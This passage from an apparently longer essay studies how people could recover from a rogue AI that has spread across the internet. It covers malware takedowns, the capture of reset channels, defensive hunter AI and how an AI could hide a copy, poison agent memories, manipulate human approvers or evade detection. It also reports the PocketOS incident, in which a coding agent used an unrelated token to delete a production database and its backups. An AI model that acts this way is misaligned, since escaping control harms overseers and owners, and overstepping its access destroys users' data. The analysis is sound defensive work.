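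Police had therefore arranged to remove Emotet from a huge number of machines on a single day. But the file removed only Emotet and left any other malware that Emotet had brought in, so the computers were not in a known-good state. By November, Emotet's operators were rebuilding their network with the help of another botnet.

Investigators removed the PlugX spying malware in a similar way. A French security company had found that PlugX would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command and used it under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, cleaning about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The command itself would have worked in seconds, so the pace of roughly 30 a day was probably due more to finding the machines and getting permission.

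These clean-ups worked because the malware accepted commands from whoever controlled its servers. A capable AI system could easily avoid this weakness by requiring a signature on every command. The makers of the Mozi botnet did this, and the shutdown order that somebody sent to Mozi's devices in 2023 carried a valid signature. Either the makers sent it or somebody had obtained their keys. Responders shouldn't count on finding an AI system's keys, so they would need one of the legitimate channels.

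#### When the operators fight back

In December 2023 the FBI deleted the KV botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used them to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI also blocked the routers' communication with the botnet. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, restarting a router removed this protection and left the router open to reinfection. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued fixes.

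The best measurements of what followed come from *KV-botnet*, by Lumen, an American network company that carries a lot of internet traffic. The operators had been taking over just over 100 devices a month. Between 8 and 11 December, apparently in response to the FBI, their server contacted 3,045. These included 2,158 firewalls of one NetGear model, about a third of all the firewalls of that model on the internet. Lumen found that 630 of the 3,045 devices were in contact with the server on more than one day, and calls this a net reinfection rate of 20.69%. Repeated contact doesn't prove infection, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many devices were reinfected.

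The epidemic model treats b as a constant, but these operators noticed the clean-up and greatly increased their efforts within days. An AI system could react in minutes. The resets alone didn't stop the operators. Lumen null-routed their servers in December and their backup servers in January, and then judged the main part of the botnet inert.

Another part, called JDY, survived. Lumen suspects that the FBI hadn't targeted it. JDY fell from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024, and researchers at another security company saw renewed activity that September, as SecurityWeek reported. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500 devices again, according to *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026).

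Operators can also attack the people removing their malware. In September 2024 the FBI took over the servers behind another Chinese botnet, made up of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices, and sent commands to disable the malware. According to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic. The attack failed, but any server that sends out a universal reset would be an obvious target.

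#### The operations of 2026

In April 2026 the FBI remotely repaired home and small-office routers in more than 23 American states. Russian military intelligence had changed the routers' settings so that some people who looked up a site such as Microsoft's webmail reached a fake copy. The FBI restored the settings and blocked the access the hackers had used. An owner can undo the repair with a factory reset, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. Resetting a suspicious router, the usual response, could therefore make it vulnerable again unless the owner also updates its firmware.

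Most of the year's other operations took down the operators' servers but left the malware on the infected devices. In May, Dutch authorities and a hosting provider shut down 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million devices for Asocks, a service that sold access to other people's internet connections. Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026) points out that the malware was still on every device, where a new operator could use it, although HotHardware's *17 Million Devices Just Got Rescued From A Massive Global Botnet* made the operation sound like a clean-up.

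In July the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a similar service using more than two million devices, mostly Android televisions and streaming boxes. Google used one of its own update channels to flag the apps involved (Jacobs, *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet*), which is a small example of a legitimate channel helping with a clean-up. However, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Your Smart TV Secretly Helping Hackers?*, many of the devices had malicious software on them before anyone first switched them on. A factory reset might reinstall it.

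On 31 August investigators disrupted Sality, a botnet dating from 2003 whose machines pass commands directly to one another. They diverted its communications, seized its domains and relied on internet providers to help notify the owners of infected machines (the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*). In November they removed the Gootloader malware from just over 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and the owners of those still infected again depended on being notified (the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026).

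Freeing machines without repairing them can be risky. In August 2025 American authorities took down a botnet and left up to 95,000 vulnerable devices without an operator. Rival criminals raced to claim them, and one botnet, Aisuru, got more than a quarter, according to Jacobs in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. Investigators disrupted Aisuru and three other botnets the following March.

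#### A botnet that outlived its operators

Mozi is the closest real example of the balance in the epidemic model. It spread among routers and video recorders from 2019, and each infected device passed the malware on to others. The 2023 shutdown order should have ended it, but *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025.

Nobody seems to be running Mozi. The researchers saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, and the malware used no security flaw more recent than 2022. The typical infection lasted only about ten hours, yet the number of infected devices stayed roughly steady, so Mozi must have been infecting devices about as fast as it lost them. In September 2025, for example, the number of infected devices at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because somebody had connected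 a batch of old equipment.

Some infections lasted much longer than ten hours. Mohammed and his colleagues found 83 devices that stayed active throughout their measurements of the network's connections. These were 0.02% of all the devices they saw, but 71% of the others had them on their contact lists. After a universal reset, it would make sense to look for machines like these first, because removing them could break up the network that the others use to find one another.

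### The danger of capturing the reset channel

A channel that can reset every machine is also the best channel for an AI system to capture, because the system could use it to install its own software everywhere, or wipe everything, faster than it could spread from one machine to the next. This is the main objection to a universal reset, and attackers already look for such channels. In August 2024, SecurityWeek reports, the group behind the KV botnet exploited an unknown flaw in Versa Director, a product that internet providers use to manage customers' networks, apparently to steal passwords that would let it into those networks. In October 2023, attackers permanently disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to one American provider's customers in 72 hours. Nobody has publicly explained how they got in.

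One safeguard is to make resets work only with software signed by a key that is kept offline. An AI system that breaks into the update servers then can't make devices accept anything new. It might still insert malicious code into the software before people sign it, as human attackers did at SolarWinds. Separate teams can reduce this risk by building the software independently from the same source code and checking that the results match.

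The channel's owner can also require several signers. Suppose that seven organisations hold one key each and any five can authorise a reset. If an intruder has a 10% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing five or more is about 0.02%, compared with 10% for a single key. But if each organisation also has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, there is a 2.6% chance that fewer than five can sign. The thefts may also not be independent, because an AI system that finds a flaw in one organisation's equipment can use it against any other that bought the same model. The signers should therefore use different equipment.

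A third precaution is to test the reset in stages on isolated machines of every common type, and then release it to everyone at once. A staged release, starting with a small group of machines, could have limited CrowdStrike's faulty update to a few thousand computers. But staging the release of a reset would give the AI system time to recapture machines, which a universal reset is meant to prevent. If the release took five days, the AI system would have a warning and several days to retake the first machines, or to learn how to block the reset on the rest. Testing beforehand delays the reset, and a rare type of machine may still fail.

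Limiting what the channel can do would also help. If the organisation that triggers a reset can only make devices reinstall software their makers have already signed, an intruder who captures the trigger can cause a severe outage but can't take over the devices. The devices would also have to refuse old versions, or the intruder could make them reinstall one with a known flaw.

These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. How much the objection counts against a universal reset depends on the channel. Microsoft, Apple and Google can already change the software on most of the world's PCs and phones, and an AI system could try to capture those channels whether or not anyone plans to use them for a reset, so preparing them for an emergency adds fairly little danger. Forced-reset hardware, however, would give somebody new power over devices, including the power to override their owners.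 That seems reasonable for a company's own cameras, but it would be much more dangerous if one authority could reset everyone's.

### Holdouts and infected storage

Even a reset that nobody captures has to reach machines whose owners don't cooperate. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an essay on an online forum, imagines the most favourable conditions, in which every government agrees to a worldwide shutdown, announces the hour in newspapers and on television, and enforces it with police and a power cut. People then restart every computer from a government disc before anyone reconnects it to the internet. The essay argues that this would still fail because the work would take days, hospitals have their own power, and some people would reload saved games from infected memory sticks or refuse to take part, suspecting a conspiracy. An AI system could also have paid somebody to keep a disc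 and install its contents later, without telling them what was on it.

PlugX spread through USB devices, according to The Trumpet's *FBI Wipes Chinese Malware Off Thousands of American Computers*. A command that deletes it from a computer can't clean an unplugged memory stick. Many of the NetNut televisions were infected before their owners unpacked them, and Mozi has survived for years on devices that nobody fixed.

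But a holdout matters much less if it can't run the model. An infected camera that misses the reset keeps its malware and can perhaps infect other cameras, as Mozi's devices do, but it can't invent a new attack when people patch the flaw it exploits. If no host machine survives, the remaining malware behaves like an ordinary worm, and people can lower b and expect it to stay low.

If a reset misses 1,000 of 10 million machines at random, and one machine in 100,000 can host the model, there is a 99% chance that none of the missed machines can host it. If one machine in 1,000 can host it, the chance is only 37%. The chance therefore depends heavily on the size of the model. A gaming PC could run a small model from a memory stick, but a copy of a trillion-parameter model can't run without specialised servers. The misses also wouldn't be random, because the AI system would try hardest to protect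 its hosts.

The essay makes a similar distinction, saying that defenders only need to keep an AI system off enough of the "serious" devices, those with the processing power, storage and connections to be useful to it. In 2013, it estimated that there were about a million of these, counting all the computers in an office or on a campus as one. Its idea of a serious device was much broader than the hardware that large AI models need today.

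Holdouts are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a universal reset could eradicate an AI system that runs on a small model. They are a weaker reason if the model is large and responders first find and stop the data centres that can run it. In either case, the reset could still reduce the AI system from millions of machines to thousands. The essay's two examples of holdouts pose different risks. A hospital that stays online through the reset may have a thousand infected machines but no hardware that can run the model, while the gamer with the infected memory stick probably owns a powerful graphics card.

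## Using defensive AI, and facing an attacker more capable than the defenders

A universal reset will miss some machines, and people may be too slow to catch an AI system that keeps moving from one machine to another. Defenders could use their own AI systems against it. Vermeer considers two tools for use after a rogue AI has spread around the world. "Digital vermin" would take computing resources away from it, and "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove it. He thinks these are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative because nobody has built either.

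### Digital vermin

The idea comes from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer's vermin would be released deliberately. They would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations.

If a processor divides its time evenly among running programs, and the AI system runs one program while the vermin run nine, the AI system gets a tenth of the processor's time. On a host machine, memory might matter more. The weights of Kimi K2 take up about 1,000 of the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s, so vermin that seized 300 gigabytes first would leave too little room to load the model. But an AI system that already had administrator rights could stop the vermin's programs.

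Vermeer lists three requirements. First, the vermin must be able to break into machines and stay there. He thinks this is realistic, because a rogue AI on this scale would show that such skills exist. But the rogue AI might have closed the flaws on the machines it holds. Second, the vermin must modify themselves well enough to colonise new kinds of machine and survive attempts to remove them. Vermeer doubts that they could keep this up against a very capable AI. Third, they would ideally have a kill switch, which he treats as optional partly because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

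If the vermin obeyed only a signed shutdown order, the rogue AI could not forge one without the private key. Self-modification is a harder problem, because some copies may lose the code that checks for the order, and any one of them could restart the spread.

### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would also have to break into machines. It would need to defeat an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power, while staying under human control or reliably sharing human aims. Vermeer suspects no system could do both. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would give the target time to move, but without that requirement, people would have released a second AI system that acts on its own across a huge number of machines. A "guardrail" AI that supervises the hunter might slow it down just as much as human approval would. Gruetzemacher also expects an effective hunter would need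 to be about as unconstrained as its target.

Vermeer's main reason for hope is that defenders could give the hunter entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. This could make up for the limits on the hunter if more computing power makes an AI more capable. But Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the effect of an advance in AI depends on who has access to it, what it costs, how much memory it needs and how fast it runs. The defenders' data centres are a big advantage if the best methods need large servers, but they help much less if a model that fits on a gaming computer does almost as well. Defenders also lose the advantage if they have had to switch off those data centres to stop the rogue AI.

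Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about when to use these tools. Vermeer suggests using them first, then shutting down the internet to limit what is left of the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher wants containment first, because a hunter can't immediately cut off the rogue AI's power or network connections. A hunter that spreads over the network can't reach parts that have been disconnected, but the rogue AI can keep moving while they stay connected. People could instead carry the hunter into each disconnected part and run it there on a clean server. This would take many servers and staff, but the disconnection would also confine the hunter if it went wrong.

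### Welchia and Hajime

People have released self-spreading clean-up programs without the computer owners' permission. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A week after it appeared, somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi, which broke into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

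Welchia fixed many computers, but it sent out so many test messages to find new ones that it clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, slowed the network shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps, and interrupted the State Department's checks on visa applicants. Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest measures in one part of his framework, but in a footnote he puts Vermeer's tools a class higher. The disruption Welchia caused supports putting them in the higher class.

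Hajime appeared in October 2016, soon after Mirai, and spread to the same kinds of cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords. It then closed four of the network ports, or numbered entry points, through which Mirai and similar malware got in. In a message left on the devices, its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions, and researchers found no code in Hajime for attacking anyone. The security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices in April 2017.

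Hajime's protection was temporary because it ran only in a device's working memory. A restart removed it and reopened the ports, with the factory password still in place. Internet providers use one of those ports to manage customers' routers, so Hajime may also have blocked a legitimate way of repairing them. Its author could also send it new code at any time, so the owners had to trust a stranger's intentions.

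Hajime is probably the closest real example of digital vermin, because it kept a rival out by occupying devices first. But its rival followed a fixed program, as did Blaster, so neither case shows what would happen if the rival noticed the clean-up program and changed its methods.

### What defensive AI could do in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that defensive AI works comes from finding and repairing flaws in software. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that do this without human help. The seven finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In October Google reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

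In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's maker rated as high severity. The model was much worse at exploiting these flaws, succeeding only twice in several hundred attempts, which looked encouraging for defenders. In April, however, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the test. The company also said that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found did not yet have a fix, and a flaw remains a danger until someone writes a fix and owners install it.

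These systems could still help a great deal in a recovery. If they repair flaws before an attacking AI finds them, it will retake fewer machines after each reset. They can also speed up scoping, as language models did at Hugging Face. But in both tasks the defensive AI examines code or logs, which don't adapt to it as an attacker can.

In 2025, Francesco Balassone and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time in 23 security contests. The defending agents patched their systems in 54% of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in only 28%. The defenders' lead disappeared under more realistic conditions. They patched their systems and kept their services running in 24% of cases, and did both while also keeping out every attacker in only 15%. Even this was easier than removing a rogue AI, because the defenders started with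 machines they controlled and the attackers had no head start.

### Keeping a defensive AI under control

A hunter that can enter any machine and delete what it finds would be an obvious target. A rogue AI could try to steal the hunter's keys, send it false orders, or leave text in files and logs that it mistakes for instructions (prompt injection). In the METR and Redwood investigation of the July attack, the model reading the agents' records often adopted the agents' point of view, even though nobody had designed those records to mislead it. If the hunter and its target were versions of the same model, they might share weaknesses, or even cooperate.

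Defenders can reduce these risks by using narrow tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people should build trustworthy tools instead. A system that only proposes repairs is one such tool. It needs no internet access, other software can test each repair, and a person can decide whether to install it. An attacker who corrupted the system would still have to get a bad repair past the tests and the person.

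Vermeer also describes his tools as narrow, with their autonomy removed or restricted. That seems hard to reconcile with a hunter/killer AI, which he wants to break into unfamiliar machines, stay there and outmanoeuvre an opponent that adapts. Those tasks seem to require a fairly general and independent system. Narrow tools are easier to justify on machines whose owners cooperate, because the owners can install the tools themselves. If an AI system has locked an owner out of a machine, a technician could reset the machine with a USB stick, without using a hunter/killer AI.

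### Is recovery from a superintelligence hopeless?

All of this assumes that defenders can keep up with their opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose any conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. They compare this to chess, where a person playing against the best program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. They also argue that people would not survive a failure and so could not learn from it. Gruetzemacher thinks that assumptions like these help explain why so few researchers have studied recovery.

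Some researchers at RAND disagree. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon look for limits that apply to any intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose building defences on these limits. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim a perfect defence is possible. They want safeguards that slow an attack, make it take more resources and make it easier to notice, so that people have time to respond.

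They describe the opposing view as treating superintelligence as all but omnipotent, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument. A chess program wins within the rules, and a superintelligence could likewise win within the laws of physics by finding something that people overlooked. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many such oversights people could correct beforehand.

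#### Limits that defenders could use

Vermeer and Heitzenrater explain their approach with a story in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, and Alice and Bob add defences in response. They move their keys off the computer, shield their equipment so it leaks no radio signals, and switch to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and never reused.

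To encrypt the message 1011 with the key 0110, Alice flips every bit of the message that lines up with a 1 in the key, and sends 1101. AIvan can't work backwards, because for every possible four-bit message there is a key that would have produced 1101, and all the keys are equally likely. In symbols, where M is the message and C is what AIvan intercepts:

P(M | C) = P(M)

Seeing C therefore tells AIvan nothing new about M, however intelligent it is.

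Most encryption has a weaker guarantee. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at 100 billion billion a second would take roughly 100 billion years. But nobody has proved that no faster method exists. In 2026 Anthropic published research in which its models attacked ciphers. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, by a cryptography researcher, judges that AI systems can now combine known attacks into new ones and extend them, apparently without detailed human help, though the researcher does not consider this superintelligent yet. A recovery plan meant to last for years should still allow for any particular cipher being broken.

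A one-time pad hides a message but does not stop anyone from changing it. If AIvan knows which bit in a message to Bob means "reconnect the power station", it can flip that bit in transit without reading the message. Alice and Bob would need a separate authentication code, which can have a similar mathematical guarantee if they use each key only once.

Physics also limits what an AI system can predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors keep growing. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that uncertainty at the scale of atoms therefore makes some future events unpredictable at any level of intelligence. If errors double every day, measurements a million times more precise extend a forecast by only 20 days. An AI system planning a long campaign would have to accept some risk of failure, which Gruetzemacher hopes could deter it. This unpredictability helps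 defenders less once the conflict has begun, because the AI system can watch what people do and adjust.

The limits apply to defenders too. Rice's theorem, a result in computing, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will behave in a particular way. Defenders therefore cannot be certain of recognising every disguised copy of an AI system. Owners can avoid this problem by accepting only software that exactly matches a known-good copy, since comparing two files is easy. But somebody still has to check that the known-good copy is harmless.

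#### Flawed implementations

Lohn thinks a very intelligent AI is unlikely to break a mathematical limit. He expects it to find unanticipated ways around the assumptions behind the limit, or behind the system that relies on it. Human attackers have often done this. In the 1940s, Soviet officials printed some pages of their one-time pads twice. When two messages share a key, combining them cancels it out:

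C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

American and British codebreakers read parts of thousands of Soviet messages because some pages of the Soviet one-time pads had been duplicated. The proof that one-time pads are secret was still correct, but it assumes that no page is used twice, and the Soviet pads no longer met that condition. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a forum post about confining a superintelligence with encryption, acknowledges that one-time pads failed in the Second World War despite their theoretical strength.

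Physical isolation has also failed. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, most likely after somebody carried it in on a USB stick. An offline signing key has a similar weakness, because people have to bring software to it and carry the signed result away.

The limits can still be useful despite these failures. A short list of simple, separate safeguards, such as a shutdown lever or a key in a safe, is much easier to check than all the software in a power company, and could give people somewhere to start a recovery. It would not protect the company's other systems, and the company would have to install the safeguards before the AI system arrived.

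#### Manipulated people

An AI system that can't get past a safeguard could try to persuade somebody to let it through. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels" for this reason. They argue that persuasion may fail and that each attempt risks exposing the AI system. They recommend requiring several people to approve an important action, or dividing a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

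Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of persuading any one person and needs to persuade three. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If each person who refuses also has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, there is a 78% chance that at least one reports it.

Their decisions may not be independent, because a convincing fake emergency could fool all three at once. If the AI system has a 5% chance of finding such a story, its overall chance of success rises to almost 6%, and adding more people does little to reduce it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. Approvers who meet in person and check the facts through different channels are harder to fool together.

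In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI in text conversations to test whether he could persuade volunteers to release it after they had resolved not to. He reportedly succeeded in three of five attempts. The results are weak evidence because he kept the conversations private and had few volunteers. He also never had to persuade several people at once.

Until a superintelligence exists, defenders can test safeguards only against less capable attackers, such as current AI systems and skilled humans. A safeguard that fails these tests would almost certainly fail against a more capable attacker, but one that passes may still have a flaw that only a superintelligence would find.

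## Restoring services without letting the AI system back in

People will want to use their machines again after disconnecting, stopping or resetting them, but Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before eradicating the AI system "essentially resets the clock". A second recovery could be harder than the first, because the AI system will have learned from its failed attempt and people will have used up their stocks of fuel, medicine and spare equipment.

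Containment can end in stages. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin while the AI system is contained but not yet eradicated, although it will be slower and more painful. For instance, engineers could restore electricity while computers stay disconnected, so a hospital would have working lights and ventilators long before it had the internet. If people had cut the power, he suggests disconnecting the networks before switching it back on, so that any surviving hosts restart in isolation.

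### What evidence could justify reconnecting

Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that a copy of the AI system survives in a disconnected network. They watch the network for 30 days and see nothing. If h is the chance they started with, and d is the chance that a surviving copy would have shown itself by then, the chance that a copy survives is now

P(survives | silence) = h(1 − d) ÷ (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

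A month of monitoring might have a 95% chance of detecting a worm that constantly tries to spread. If there was a 50% chance that the worm was still present, a month with no detections lowers it to about 5%. For a system that is waiting for the network to reopen, the chance of detection might be 10%, and the same month lowers the chance that it is present only to 47%. Another month of monitoring would hardly help, because a system that stays quiet until the restrictions end doesn't become easier to detect over time.

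Responders learn more from what they have done to the machines than from how the machines behave.

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen suspicious activity | Rules out an intruder that can't keep still | The AI system is waiting |
| Technicians have reset every machine in the network | Removes copies and malware whether or not anyone found them | The clean software or the firmware was compromised |
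| Security chips report the expected startup software | Shows which machines started correctly | The AI system got in after startup |
| Staff have accounted for every machine that could host the model | Leaves any remaining malware without a model to direct it | The model is smaller than people assumed |
| Investigators know how the AI system got in and have closed that route | Makes recapture harder | It had a second route |
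| Nobody has used the fake passwords that staff planted | Any use would reveal an intruder | The AI system recognised them as fakes |

Responders could also try to provoke a hidden copy of the AI system into acting. They could build a sealed network from some of the suspect machines, feed it false news that the emergency is over, and see whether a copy becomes active. Activity would confirm that a copy is there, but a lack of it would be harder to interpret, because a capable system might suspect a test and stay inactive.

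*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that proving a recovery is much harder than proving an attack, because one successful route shows that an attack works, while a recovery has to deal with every place from which the problem could start again. The paper surveys research on AI agents that store memories, skills and working rules and reuse them later. Most of this research tests whether a defence blocks harmful material at the time, and very little checks whether that material is gone from everything derived from it.

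Their survey suggests a way for an AI system to return that an ordinary malware search would miss. The system could leave instructions in the stored memory of a company's own AI agents. If technicians removed every copy of the system but restored those memories along with the company's other files, the company's agents could start following the instructions. Until people can check such memories properly, restarting the agents with empty memories is probably safer.

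### The first trusted machine

Technicians reset a laptop from a USB stick prepared on a clean machine, but that machine also needed clean software. In an ordinary incident, the software's maker supplies a clean copy. If the AI system may have gained access to the makers' systems too, people need a first machine that they can trust without relying on any other.

Reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, cannot establish that the program is safe. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and it could add malicious code in the process. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated Unix's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the change,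 so he made a second one that inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. Anyone who used the existing compiler to translate this clean source still got a compromised compiler.

An AI system that had tampered with one widely used compiler could return through new software built with that compiler, even if people had inspected every line of the source code.

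#### Checking with a second compiler

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, which he set out most fully in his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second, unrelated compiler. To check compiler A, the technician needs A's source code and the second compiler, T:

1. She uses T to translate A's source code. The result, A1, differs from A byte by byte because T translates differently, but it should behave the same way.
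2. She uses A1 to translate A's source code again. This gives A2.
3. She compares A2 with the copy of A that A produces from its own source code. If A is honest, and always gives the same output for the same input, the two files match exactly.

If they differ, either somebody has tampered with a compiler or something else in the process has varied, such as a date stored in the file. Wheeler tested four compilers, including GCC, which is used to build much of the world's open-source software, and the test detected the one that somebody had deliberately corrupted, a small Lisp compiler.

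Compiler T can have bugs, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden trick. For a recovery, the best choice is probably a compiler on a factory-pressed disc that is older than the AI system, running on a computer of about the same age that has not been online since. If that compiler is too old to translate modern source code, the technician has to work forward through the versions in between.

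#### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Other programmers have tried to avoid relying on any existing compiler. They start with a program so small that a person can check every byte by hand, and use it to build a slightly larger one, then a simple compiler, and eventually GCC. In April 2023 the developers of Guix, a free collection of software for Linux, announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that more than 22,000 packages could now be traced back to a program of 357 bytes. They still needed a much larger ready-made program to direct the build, and a previously compiled Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) to run it on. A related project, live-bootstrap, removes the need for an existing kernel by starting on a PC with no operating system.

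To begin recovery, groups in several countries could each build the same tools from the same tiny starting program, then compare the files' hashes by telephone.

The method still relies on the PC's processor and firmware, and it works only for software whose source code is available. Outsiders can't rebuild Windows or macOS, so most office PCs would depend on Microsoft or Apple doing the equivalent work internally. Software built correctly from malicious source code is also still malicious, and source code is hard to check because there is so much of it. The Linux kernel alone has around 40 million lines. In 2024 an engineer found that a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, had hidden a way to break in among the files of an official release. Anyone who rebuilt that release would have rebuilt the flaw. Responders could use versions from before the AI system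 existed, but they would then have to fix all the security flaws discovered since.

### Backups

A hospital can do little with a clean machine until it restores its patients' records, normally from a backup. An AI system trying to prevent recovery therefore has a reason to destroy backups first.

Owners can keep a backup offline, on a tape or disk that no computer can reach, or in storage that blocks changes and deletion until a set date. An offline disk is exposed as soon as somebody plugs it into a compromised machine, so technicians should restore from a duplicate. Storage that blocks changes depends on the provider's systems, including whatever lets its administrators make exceptions. Encrypted backups cannot be read if the only key was in a directory that the AI system erased.

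#### PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent hit a password problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.

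The backups were deleted too, because they belonged to the same volume. Railway states in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

Railway did recover the data, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, but does not explain which copy Railway restored. Either way, PocketOS could not have recovered by itself from the backups it could see.

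Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent had used an older programming interface that carried them out at once. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and extended it to backups. The delay would have saved PocketOS's data, because its founder noticed the deletion immediately. It gives less protection against an intruder that quietly deletes the backups at the start of a long weekend, or that can use the same token to stop the owner from cancelling the deletion.

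The agent wasn't trying to escape anyone's control, and it stopped only because its task ended. An AI system that meant to cause harm would also have looked for the copies at the other site. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*, by an executive at the backup company Commvault, recommends checking whether a company's working systems and its backups share credentials or administrators. The advice is sound, though his employer sells such services. At least one copy should be inaccessible to every account that can access the original.

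#### Choosing a date

A backup made after the AI system got in may contain its malware or altered records, so responders want the latest copy from before the intrusion. That copy exists only if the owner keeps backups for longer than the intruder went unnoticed. Railway's documented schedules keep daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Intruders had been active in Barracuda's email gateways for about seven months when the company identified the flaw they were exploiting, so under these schedules every surviving backup could have been made after they arrived.

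If responders don't know when the intrusion began but can recognise its traces in a backup, they can use binary search to find the last clean copy. They check the middle backup, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Seven checks are enough for 90 daily backups. But if they don't know how to recognise the earliest traces, they will choose a backup made after the intrusion began.

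Restoring an older backup also loses more data. A hospital that restores a three-month-old copy loses three months of test results and prescriptions. To reduce this loss, technicians can install programs fresh from a trusted source and take only the data from a newer backup. They can then compare that data with the older copy and have staff check the most important differences, such as those in drug doses or bank details, against paper records.

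### What has to start first

Even with clean machines and good backups, services can't all restart at once, because many of them depend on one another. A power company needs communications to coordinate its substations, and the telephone network needs grid power once its batteries run down. Engineers at both companies may have to log in through a directory server, which also needs power and a network. If the server's clock is wrong, it may reject their logins, because certificates are valid only between certain dates.

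If service A needs B and B needs C, they have to be restored in the order C, B, A. If C also needs A, no order works, and people have to break the loop by temporarily replacing one of the services. A few power stations can start without outside electricity. Battery-powered radios can stand in for the telephone network, and a printed staff list and an emergency password kept in a safe can stand in for the directory. Owners have to find these loops in advance, because each company usually knows only what its own services need.

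#### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

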